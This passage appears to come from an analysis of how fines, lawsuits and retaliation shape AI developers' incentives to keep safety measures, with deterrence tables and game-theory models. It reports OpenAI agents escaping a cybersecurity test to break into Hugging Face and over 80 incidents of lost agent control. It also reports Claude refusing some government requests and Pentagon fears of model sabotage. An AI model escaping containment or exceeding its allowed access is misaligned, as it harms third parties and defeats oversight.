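The European Union has the heaviest fines. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the part of the AI Act on fines for developers of general-purpose models, sets a maximum of 3% of worldwide revenue in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, supplies misleading information, denies access to a model for evaluation or doesn't carry out a measure it has requested.

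The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply to new models, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), postponing the main rules for high-risk uses of AI but leaving the powers over general-purpose models unchanged.

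American fines are much smaller. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, 2025), has a maximum fine of $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Legislators had cut this from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York also cut its maximum fines. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The earlier limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

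| Law | Maximum fine | Applies from | Share of $50 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | 2 August 2026 | 3% |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | 0.002% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 1 January 2027 | 0.002%, then 0.006% |

The example developer takes in about $1 million every ten minutes. New York's original $30 million penalty would have been only 0.06% of the developer's annual revenue, so it was already a weak deterrent before the cuts weakened it further.

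Both state laws penalize large developers for failing to publish required documents, making false statements, not reporting incidents and not following their own safety frameworks. The last penalty resembles the proposal to punish only broken commitments, except that every large developer must have a framework. However, New York lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore escape a costly rule by openly removing it from its framework, though it might have to explain the change to customers and reporters.

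New York does solve one problem from the previous section by making large developers share the running costs of the office that oversees them. They may not operate a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share. A developer that misses the filing faces a penalty of only $1,000 a day.

Neither the Commission nor California appears to have announced a fine under its own law by early December 2026, although it is hard to be certain. New York's law is not yet in force, so the state can't have fined anyone under it. A quick European fine was unlikely because the EU's AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and the Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

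### How likely a fine would have to be

Each shortcut stops being profitable, on average, when the chance of a fine reaches the saving from that shortcut divided by $1.5 billion, the largest possible EU fine.

| What the developer avoids | How the cost arises | Saving | Share of revenue | Chance of the maximum EU fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by the new filters | Every request | $25 million | 0.05% | 1.7% |
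| Computing for the new filters | Every request | $220 million | 0.44% | 15% |
| 1% extra computing to make up for lost ability | Every request | $250 million | 0.5% | 17% |
| A six-week delay | Every major release | $1.15 billion | 2.3% | 77% |
| 10% extra computing to make up for lost ability | Every request | $2.5 billion | 5% | Over 100% |

At a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the expected sanction is $150 million, or 0.3% of revenue. That is more than the developer loses through refusals but less than it spends on running the filters. The EU's fines could therefore make cheap precautions worthwhile, and perhaps moderately expensive ones if detection were good. They could not make a six-week delay worthwhile unless a fine were very likely. A developer that dropped both the new filters and the delay would save about $1.4 billion, so deterring it would take a 93% chance of the maximum fine.

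The American fines are smaller than every cost in the table. Even if California caught every violation, it would have to impose 25 maximum fines a year to exceed the cost of refusals alone, and 220 to exceed the cost of the computing.

These chances apply to the maximum fine, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. If it usually collected a third of the maximum, the 15% in the table would become 44%. Fast growth also weakens the fine, because the Commission calculates it from the previous year's revenue. A developer whose revenue doubles each year pays at most 1.5% of its current revenue, which doubles the chance needed.

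But the table overstates what some shortcuts are worth. A developer that answers more requests has to pay for the computing, so the extra revenue isn't all profit. A developer also can't save money it has already spent on safety. Suppose that building the filters and training the model more carefully costs $300 million once, and running the filters costs $245 million a year, including the cost of refusals. An unconstrained developer would spend $545 million in its first year of compliance, so it would start only if it faced a 36% chance of the maximum fine. A developer that has already built everything would stay constrained at 16%. This is another reason why safety is easier to maintain than to introduce.

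### What the lawsuits seek

State attorneys general have not waited for the new laws. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

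The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's older Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules on its first page, not SB 53. The older laws cover a broader range of conduct. The Unfair Competition Law applies to any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Under New York's act, which is similar to SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if somebody is hurt or if the model's deception of its developer shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that exposes data but injures nobody might not qualify.

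California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities. The total would depend mainly on how the court counts violations. The state says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalties would come to about $400,000. If OpenAI had misled a million customers about safety and the court counted each customer as a violation, they would come to $5 billion.

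Taking away profits is less of a deterrent than it sounds. If a developer that is caught loses exactly what it saved, it still comes out ahead whenever it isn't caught. Deterrence requires an additional penalty P such that q(c + P) > c, or

P > c(1 − q)/q

The additional penalty has to exceed the saving if the chance of being caught is 50%, and nine times the saving if the chance is 10%.

The case also provides rare evidence about q. According to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, so anyone who relied on its announcements knew of about a third at most. Not every incident broke a law, but the gap suggests that investigators with legal powers learn much more than the public does. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A duty to report incidents therefore works poorly without a duty to monitor, because developers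 can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to stronger safeguards and detailed reports since the attack. No court appears to have ruled on the case by early December.

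Other states are suing over what ChatGPT does to its users. Florida filed first, on 1 June. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida alleges violations of its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, along with negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A judgment of a few million dollars would be negligible for OpenAI, but making Altman personally liable for it could influence his decisions about when to release a model.

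On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits under their consumer protection laws, alleging harm to children and deception of adults. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers and much of the same text. This is an example of punishment becoming cheaper for each enforcer when several act together. These cases, too, appear to be awaiting judgment.

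A sanction supports a safety measure only if dropping that measure makes the sanction more likely. The suits over ChatGPT give developers a reason to protect children and to be careful with medical advice, but little reason to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. California's case is the closest to the kind of safety compared here, because it concerns how a company contains and monitors dangerous models during development.

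### Liability, lost customers and lost markets

In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims over children's safety on social media with 51 attorneys general, the largest recent payment by a technology company to American states. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the $17 billion deal as still subject to court approval, while *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts it at $18 billion. Meta's revenue is more than three times that of the example developer, so a settlement proportionate to the developer's revenue might be nearer $5 billion, which is still more than three times the largest EU fine.

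But courts mostly award damages for harm, and constrained developers cause some harm too. Their financial advantage therefore depends on how much less likely they are to pay than unconstrained developers, as it did with wrongful fines. Suppose an unconstrained developer has a 10% chance each year of having to pay $5 billion and a constrained one has a 4% chance. The constrained developer then saves an expected $300 million a year (6% of $5 billion), which is enough to pay for the filters in the example but not for a six-week delay. If safety measures barely changed the chance of having to pay, even very large damages would give developers little financial reason to adopt them.

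Liability also arrives late. A manager who discounts the future by 20% a year values a $5 billion payment due in five years at about $2 billion today, and may have left by then. The worst accidents could cause more damage than the company can pay for.

Customers can react faster than courts. Losing 1% of them for a year would cost the developer $500 million, the same expected loss as a one-in-three chance of the maximum EU fine. But customers can only favor the safer developer if they know which one it is. If they believe OpenAI's argument that every major lab has the same problem, they have no reason to switch. An accident then lowers trust in the whole industry, which gives no single developer a reason to be more careful. Customers also notice annoying refusals more easily than precautions that work.

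A sanction that stops sales comes closest to outweighing what a developer saves by skipping a long delay. In serious cases, the EU's AI Office can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that ignores the request. If Europe provides 20% of the developer's revenue, withdrawing all its models for six months would cost $5 billion. A 28% chance of that would offset the $1.4 billion saved by dropping both the filters and the delay. Recalling a single model would cost much less if customers switched to an older model from the same company.

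My best reading of these figures would be different for a smaller company.

A $1 million fine would cost a developer with $600 million in revenue 0.17% of that revenue, about 80 times the share that the larger developer would lose. In Europe, the €15 million limit replaces the 3% limit for companies with revenue below €500 million, so a company with €300 million in revenue could lose 5%. Fixed fines therefore take the largest share of revenue from the companies least able to build the most powerful models.

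### What data would settle the question

The cost of safety is measurable in principle. A developer could run the same model with and without each safeguard and record how much extra computing the safer version needs to perform equally well. It could publish when each model was ready for sale, when it was released and which tests caused the delay. Its customer records would show whether people who were wrongly refused leave more often than similar people who got an answer. Developers hold almost all of this information and have reasons to exaggerate the cost when they oppose a law, so an outside auditor would need to check it.

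Detection is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the violations that went unnoticed. Two independent sources of reports would allow an estimate. If inspectors find 20 violations, whistleblowers report 15, and five appear on both lists, the total is probably about 20 × 15 / 5 = 60, so the inspectors have found a third of them. This method overestimates the detection rate if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous cases.

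From January 2028, New York law will require the state's oversight office to publish a yearly report with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The totals will exclude incidents that developers failed to notice or report, so researchers will have to compare them with what emerges in court, as California has done with OpenAI's 27 public disclosures.

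## Are sanctions turned against the safety-constrained?

That comparison assumes that only developers that skip safety measures are penalized. In experiments, though, people also punish those who contribute the most or who enforce the rules, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Constrained developers then do better only if (q − w)F > c, the same condition as with mistaken fines, where w is the chance that a constrained developer is penalized. Inspectors' errors keep w above zero, and a hostile rival or government can raise it deliberately. Once w equals q, a heavier penalty doesn't help, because it hurts both kinds of developer equally.

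### Punishing people who contribute

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a public goods game with students in 16 cities. The rules resembled Fehr and Gächter's, except that each token spent on punishment took three from the punished player. Average contributions ranged from 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens.

The cities differed less in how severely people punished free riders than in how severely they punished players who had given as much as the punisher or more. Such antisocial punishment was rare in Boston. In some other cities, high contributors lost about as much to punishment as low contributors, and the option to punish did not increase cooperation. Some players seem to have been taking revenge for punishment in earlier rounds. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were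 more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. This is a correlation across 16 groups of students, so it can't establish that better courts would make people punish more fairly.

Revenge was difficult in these games because players learned how much punishment they had received but not who had imposed it. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) let players see who had punished them and strike back after each round of punishment. They retaliated against roughly a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish.

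Retaliation doesn't have to be common to have this effect, because potential enforcers anticipate it. In the earlier example, an enforcer lost 5 for each violator it sanctioned. If one sanction in four provokes a reprisal that takes another 20 from the enforcer, its average loss doubles to 10. Its disadvantage against developers that comply but leave enforcement to others doubles too. A developer that reports a rival can't easily stay anonymous if only a few companies could have known about the violation.

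### Why the models disagree

Several models of how punishment could evolve left out antisocial punishers. Rand and Nowak (2011) included them in *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games*. Players in their model can cooperate, defect or stay out of the common project, and players of each kind can punish any of the others. Under these conditions, punishment no longer increases cooperation, and selection often favours substantial antisocial punishment. Rand and Nowak concluded that punishment is mostly a way for players to protect themselves against competitors.

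García and Traulsen (2012) reached a more hopeful result in *Leaving the loners alone*. They kept the antisocial punishers but made people who stay out of the project immune to punishment, and cooperation backed by punishment prevailed again. The disagreement is therefore about whether staying out of the project also takes a player out of the conflict. For AI developers it usually doesn't, because a company that declines to join a voluntary consortium still competes with its members and can sue them or lobby against them. Rand and Nowak's assumption is therefore closer to the actual industry.

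Coordination doesn't solve the problem either. *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) reports the result stated in its title, and the model of Boyd and colleagues suggests why. In that model, each punisher loses less payoff as more players join in, so the larger side has the advantage. In a group of 18 with four enforcers, each enforcer lost 0.94 to punish one defector. If the 14 defectors could organize in the same way, each would lose only 0.08 to punish one enforcer.

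Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, describes a model in which prosocial punishment can win without reputation, group selection or the option not to take part. In groups of nine, players choose whether to contribute 1 unit to a common project. Cooperators can also put 1 unit into a fund that punishes defectors, as well as cooperators who don't contribute to the fund. Defectors can support a similar fund that punishes cooperators, as well as defectors who don't contribute to it. When the punishment funds multiply contributions by enough, cooperators who punish take over if the project does so too, but defectors who punish take over if the project yields little.

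These outcomes depend on the starting point. In Salahshour's simulations, all four types begin about equally common. But either kind of punisher can defend itself once it makes up nearly the whole population. Suppose each fund multiplies what it receives by five and spends half the money on punishing each kind of offender. A lone defector among eight punishing cooperators then faces a fine of 8 × 5 × 0.5 = 20, and so does a lone cooperator among eight punishing defectors. The model therefore shows which side wins from an even start, but not that enforcers can spread among hostile violators.

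Two other results are useful for designing an enforcement body. Very cheap punishment favours antisocial punishment, while prosocial punishment does best when supporting the fund costs about as much as contributing to the project. Prosocial punishment also does better if the fund returns unspent money to its supporters when there is nobody to punish. When players interact only with neighbours on a grid, prosocial punishment beats antisocial punishment at much lower project returns, although either kind often has to be more effective to get established.

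### How retaliation raises the critical share

Retaliation also changes the running example, in which safety costs 10 and constrained developers police each other. Suppose that unconstrained developers retaliate against constrained ones, for instance by poaching their customers with claims that safety makes products worse, or by suing them when they report violations. The average loss to a constrained developer is 6(1 − x), because there are fewer retaliators when most developers are constrained. Then

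D(x) = 20x − 10 − 6(1 − x) = 26x − 16

The critical share rises from 50% to 16/26, or about 62%. The table adds the regulator that catches 30% of violators.

| Constrained share x | Loss to retaliation | D, mutual policing, no retaliation | D, mutual policing, retaliation | D, regulator, retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | −10 | −16 | −4 |
| 25% | 4.5 | −5 | −9.5 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
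| 75% | 1.5 | +5 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | +10 | +10 | +2 |

Retaliation does more damage under the regulator. An expected sanction of 12 was enough for safety to spread from a single firm when nobody retaliated, but with retaliation safety spreads only if more than two thirds of developers are already constrained. The regulator would have to raise the expected sanction above 16 to remove that threshold. Once every developer is constrained, nobody retaliates, and safety is as stable as it was without retaliation.

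Unlike rivals, a government or a large customer can keep sanctioning constrained developers however many there are. If it takes a fixed 6 from each of them, the critical share under mutual policing rises to 80%, and the regulator's sanction of 12 is too small at every share because constrained developers lose 16 in total. If it takes 10 or more, mutual policing can't sustain safety at any share.

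### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most prominent case of a government penalizing an AI developer that refused to lift restrictions is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

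On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which keeps a company out of military systems, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. On 3 March he formalized the designation under two laws, so the case went to two courts.

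The government's central argument was about who should control the armed forces. Hegseth wrote that the military must have full access to the models for every lawful purpose, and that the president and the American people should decide the military's fate, "not unelected tech executives". Under Secretary Emil Michael gave more technical reasons in a four-page memo, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had sought a role in approving operational decisions, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation its contract allowed, and had become increasingly hostile in the press during negotiations.

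On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a hearing before acting, and had violated the first of the two laws by making the designation. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

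The government replied that it would have assessed the risk the same way if Anthropic had said nothing in public, and that it had acted only after the company refused its terms. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed, and accepting the terms would not have removed that fear. But she agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

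On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case in the California record, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Katsas also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulation.

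The two courts applied differently worded laws. The law before Lin concerns an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while the law before Katsas covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that the second definition doesn't require a bad motive. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, a report from Bot Mutiny (2026), adds that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the broader law also targets deceptive and subversive acts, so a company that openly enforces its contract should not fall under it.

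Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that he expected the court to agree, because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force until a court rules otherwise.

### Whose public good?

In a public goods game, everyone can tell who the contributors are because the experimenter decides what counts as a contribution. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what counts, and evolutionary game theory can't settle which of them is right. If the public good is protection from mass surveillance and unreliable weapons, Anthropic gave up business to provide it, and the designation was antisocial punishment. But if the public good is a military that answers to elected leaders and can rely on its equipment,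 a supplier that reserves a veto is the defector, and the Pentagon punished it for the public's benefit.

The theory can still describe how the sanction changes developers' incentives. Whatever anyone thinks of the two restrictions, the sanction puts developers that keep them at a greater disadvantage, so selection among developers that want military contracts favours those without them. Whether a developer could keep the restrictions and avoid the sanction depends on the Pentagon's motive, which the courts described differently. If the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its public criticism, as Lin found, another developer could keep the same limits and stay silent. If it acted because of the contract term, as the appeals court found, silence would not protect anyone. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

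Punishing criticism would lower q, the chance that somebody catches a violator, even if the restrictions themselves became no more expensive. Outsiders often learn about unsafe practices because a developer or its employees speak publicly, and a company that fears reprisals for speaking will report fewer violations by others.

The size of a sanction also helps to distinguish punishment from an ordinary purchasing decision. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. According to Lin's order, the company feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. Anthropic had reason to emphasize the harm, and the measures never took full effect for long.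 But Hegseth's order for contractors to end even unrelated dealings with Anthropic went well beyond what the Pentagon needed to stop using Claude.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

Before Lin suspended the measures in late March, defence contractors had begun to reduce their reliance on Claude. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation and described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and harm its reputation, according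 to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Consumers rewarded Anthropic by downloading Claude, which became the most downloaded app in the United States the day after the announcement, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Anthropic said it had more than a million sign-ups a day in the following week (Fortune, 2026). Nobody has published how many of these users stayed or paid. If 5% of seven million new users paid $20 a month for a year, they would bring in $84 million. That is close to the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement but far below the losses Anthropic feared.

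Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic in classified systems. Customers punished OpenAI to some extent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775% on the Saturday after the deal. People dispute how much less constrained OpenAI's offer was. Its agreement apparently included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

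Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, nevertheless supported Anthropic in court, as did several technology trade associations. One of these, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling exposes other suppliers to coercion. Meanwhile, one rival took the business, just as second-order free-riders benefit from the efforts of enforcers.

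Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. That made the threat believable, and it suggests that retaliation by a customer can depend on the constrained share after all. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, excluding them all would have left the Pentagon without frontier models. It could then have accepted the limits or tried to compel one of the companies to supply it. Retaliation would harm developers less if the Pentagon accepted the limits, as in the 6(1 − x) example, but not if it tried compulsion.

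### Campaign money against AI lawmakers

Companies can also retaliate against the people who write the rules. Leading the Future, a political campaign group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group's supporters argue that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation, so they too would reject the label of antisocial punishment. But for a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill, the effect is similar to counter-punishment in Nikiforakis's experiment, because the legislator alone bears the reprisal for a law that benefits many people.

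Anthropic, on the other side, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI regulation. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer after the November 2026 midterm elections, the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well. Strong AI legislation had also become much more likely, it said, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

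This is encouraging for legislators who want to regulate AI, but one election is weak evidence that such threats fail. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and Transformer found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so candidates whom the industry opposed may have won for other reasons. The spending could also have deterred legislators from proposing laws before the election, and the results don't show how often that happened.

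Legislators who sponsor AI laws are safer from campaign groups when many of them act together. A fund of $100 million can spend $10 million against each of ten sponsors, but only $1 million against each of 100. Violators in the deterrence example protected each other in the same way, by keeping the inspectors busy.

### Keeping sanctions aimed at violators

Courts are the obvious safeguard, but only one of the two acted quickly in this dispute. Lin suspended the first designation within a month of the February announcement, while the appeals court left the second in force as it considered the case. The Pentagon had ordered its staff in early March to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and that deadline passed about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. If the full court later sides with Anthropic, the company can regain the right to compete for contracts, but its former customers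 will already have moved to other models.

A hearing before the sanction takes effect would prevent some of this harm. It would also give real violators time to continue or to hide evidence, so it would lower q somewhat as well as w. The law the appeals court applied normally requires notice and a chance to respond, but lets an agency delay both if it finds an urgent threat. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined him, held that any mistake in skipping advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic had responded later without changing the Pentagon's decision. That gives agencies little reason to hold the hearing first. A better compromise might be to let an agency suspend a supplier for a few weeks without a hearing, but require one before any permanent sanction.

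Courts can enforce only the limits a law contains. Congress could restrict the designation to deception, sabotage or foreign control, as Henderson read it, and leave disagreements over contract terms to ordinary purchasing decisions. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy a model with restrictions it dislikes, but it couldn't label the supplier a security threat for offering one or tell other companies to avoid that supplier. Defenders of the ruling can object that a narrow definition might leave the military dependent on a supplier that honestly intends to restrict its product during a war. Letting the Pentagon exclude the product from its own systems would address most of that concern.

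The risk of misuse also depends on who imposes the sanctions. The Pentagon had the power to declare Anthropic a risk while it was negotiating a contract with the company and wanted a concession. Developers would have the same conflict of interest under the earlier proposal that they police each other, since each would gain customers if a competitor lost access to a market. An agency that neither buys from the accused company nor competes with it would have less to gain from a false accusation. It could still be politically biased, so it would have to publish its evidence and let a court review it.

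Secrecy protects individual enforcers, as it did in the experiments where players didn't know who had punished them. A regulator can let employees and rivals report violations confidentially, so that the accused company can't retaliate against them. But anonymous reports also make it easier to denounce a careful competitor. The regulator therefore has to check every report itself before it penalizes anyone, and it needs inspectors as well as whistleblowers.

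None of these measures would limit campaign spending much, because the First Amendment protects it as speech. Lin relied on the same amendment when she ruled for Anthropic. A country that protects developers' right to criticize the government's use of AI will usually have to protect the industry's right to campaign against AI laws too, and supporters of those laws will have to win elections despite that campaigning.

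## Do the results hold for a handful of frontier developers?

Most of the calculations so far assume so many developers that chance averages out, and the published models of AI races make much the same assumption. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated populations of between 100 and 1,024 teams that race each other in pairs. But only a few companies build frontier models. If there are five, one chief executive's decision changes the constrained share by 20 percentage points, and poor quarterly results or misjudging a rival can matter as much as the payoffs do.

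### The chance that one newcomer takes over

Han and colleagues use a copying rule that allows for such accidents. Now and then a developer compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen rival, and copies the rival with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−b × (rival's payoff − own payoff)))

The number b is the strength of selection. If b is zero, the developer has a 50% chance of copying a rival, whatever the rival earns. If b is 0.1, it has a 73% chance of copying a rival that earns 10 points more than it does, and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 10 points less. If b is 1, it almost never copies a rival that earns 10 points less.

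When developers only copy each other, one strategy eventually takes over the industry. The fixation probability is the chance that a single newcomer's strategy does so. Among N developers, a strategy with no advantage or disadvantage has a fixation probability of 1/N, because each developer's strategy is equally likely to take over.

To calculate it for safety constraints, let D(j) be the advantage of being constrained when j developers are. The next change is then r(j) = e^(−bD(j)) times as likely to remove a constrained developer as to add one, and the fixation probability of one constrained newcomer is

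ρ = 1 / (1 + r(1) + r(1)r(2) + … + r(1)r(2)⋯r(N − 1))

Under mutual policing, D was 20x − 10. With five developers, x = j/5. The table uses b = 0.1.

| Constrained developers | Advantage D | r | Product of the r values so far | Chance that constraint takes over from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 13% |
| 2 | −2 | 1.22 | 2.23 | 36% |
| 3 | +2 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 64% |
| 4 | +6 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 87% |

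The products add up to 6.87, so ρ = 1/7.87, or about 0.13. This is below the 0.20 of a neutral strategy but well above zero, whereas under the replicator equation a constrained share of 20% always dies out. With fifty developers, the same formula gives about 5 in 10 million, because the constrained strategy has to get through a long series of steps with the odds slightly against it at each one.

The payoffs are symmetric around one half, so a fully constrained industry switches as easily as a fully unconstrained one. If one developer a year tried the other approach, an industry of five would switch about once every eight years, and an industry of fifty about once every two million years. A safety norm among a few developers is therefore easier both to start and to lose than the earlier sections suggested.

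The next table compares mutual policing with the regulator that catches 30% of violators. That regulator gives constrained developers an advantage of 2 at every share.

| Chance that one newcomer takes over | 5 developers | 50 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral strategy | 20% | 2% |
| Mutual policing, constrained newcomer | 13% | 0.00005% |
| Mutual policing, unconstrained newcomer | 13% | 0.00005% |
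| Regulator, constrained newcomer | 29% | 18% |
| Regulator, unconstrained newcomer | 13% | 0.001% |

The last row shows that deterrence is weaker in a small industry. In a large industry, a sanction slightly above the cost of safety was enough. With five developers, the same sanction leaves a 13% chance that a single developer experimenting with violation ends the safety norm. If such experiments are rare but continue indefinitely, the industry is constrained only about 69% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require an expected sanction of about 17.4 instead of 12. A regulator of a few firms needs a wider margin because it can't rely on the firms' mistakes averaging out.

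Small group size helps the enforcers because a violator never deals with itself. Among five developers, a lone constrained developer is therefore one of four possible partners for each violator, not one of five. With that correction, a constrained newcomer under mutual policing has an 18% probability of taking over, while a violator in a constrained industry has a 6% probability. With fifty developers, both probabilities remain below one in a million.

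These results depend heavily on b, which nobody has measured for AI companies. At b = 1, the 13% falls to less than 0.03%. Cimpeanu and colleagues use b = 1 in a race where payoffs differ by tens of points. If five teams followed that rule at a disaster probability of 0.6, a lone safe team would earn nothing while its rivals averaged 37.5, and safety would almost never take over. Having few companies helps the weaker strategy only when they often misjudge which strategy earns more, or care about something else.

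### One third and one half

Martin Nowak and colleagues found a simple rule in 2004 for when a newcomer does better than a neutral strategy. If selection is weak and the population large, its critical share has to be below one third. The reason is that every takeover passes through the low shares, while many attempts end there, so a disadvantage at the start counts for more than an equal advantage near the end. When selection is weak, the advantage at share x has a weight of 1 − x. For an advantage that rises in a straight line from a critical share x*, the weighted total is proportional to

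1/6 − x*/2

which is positive when x* is below one third. In the example, x* is 20/F, so the penalty F would have to exceed 60 instead of 40.

"Weak" is a hard condition to satisfy, because small disadvantages accumulate over many steps. At F = 60 and b = 0.1, a constrained newcomer among five developers takes over with a probability of 23%, slightly above the 20% for a neutral strategy, as expected near the threshold. Among fifty developers, its chance is about 4 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a neutral strategy. The one-third rule is therefore safer to apply to a small industry with noisy decisions than to a large one, even though its usual derivation assumes a large population.

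Risk dominance uses one half instead of one third because it compares how easily constraint replaces violation with how easily the reverse happens. Both changes can be extremely unlikely, as they are with fifty developers, so a risk-dominant safety norm might still take too long to emerge.

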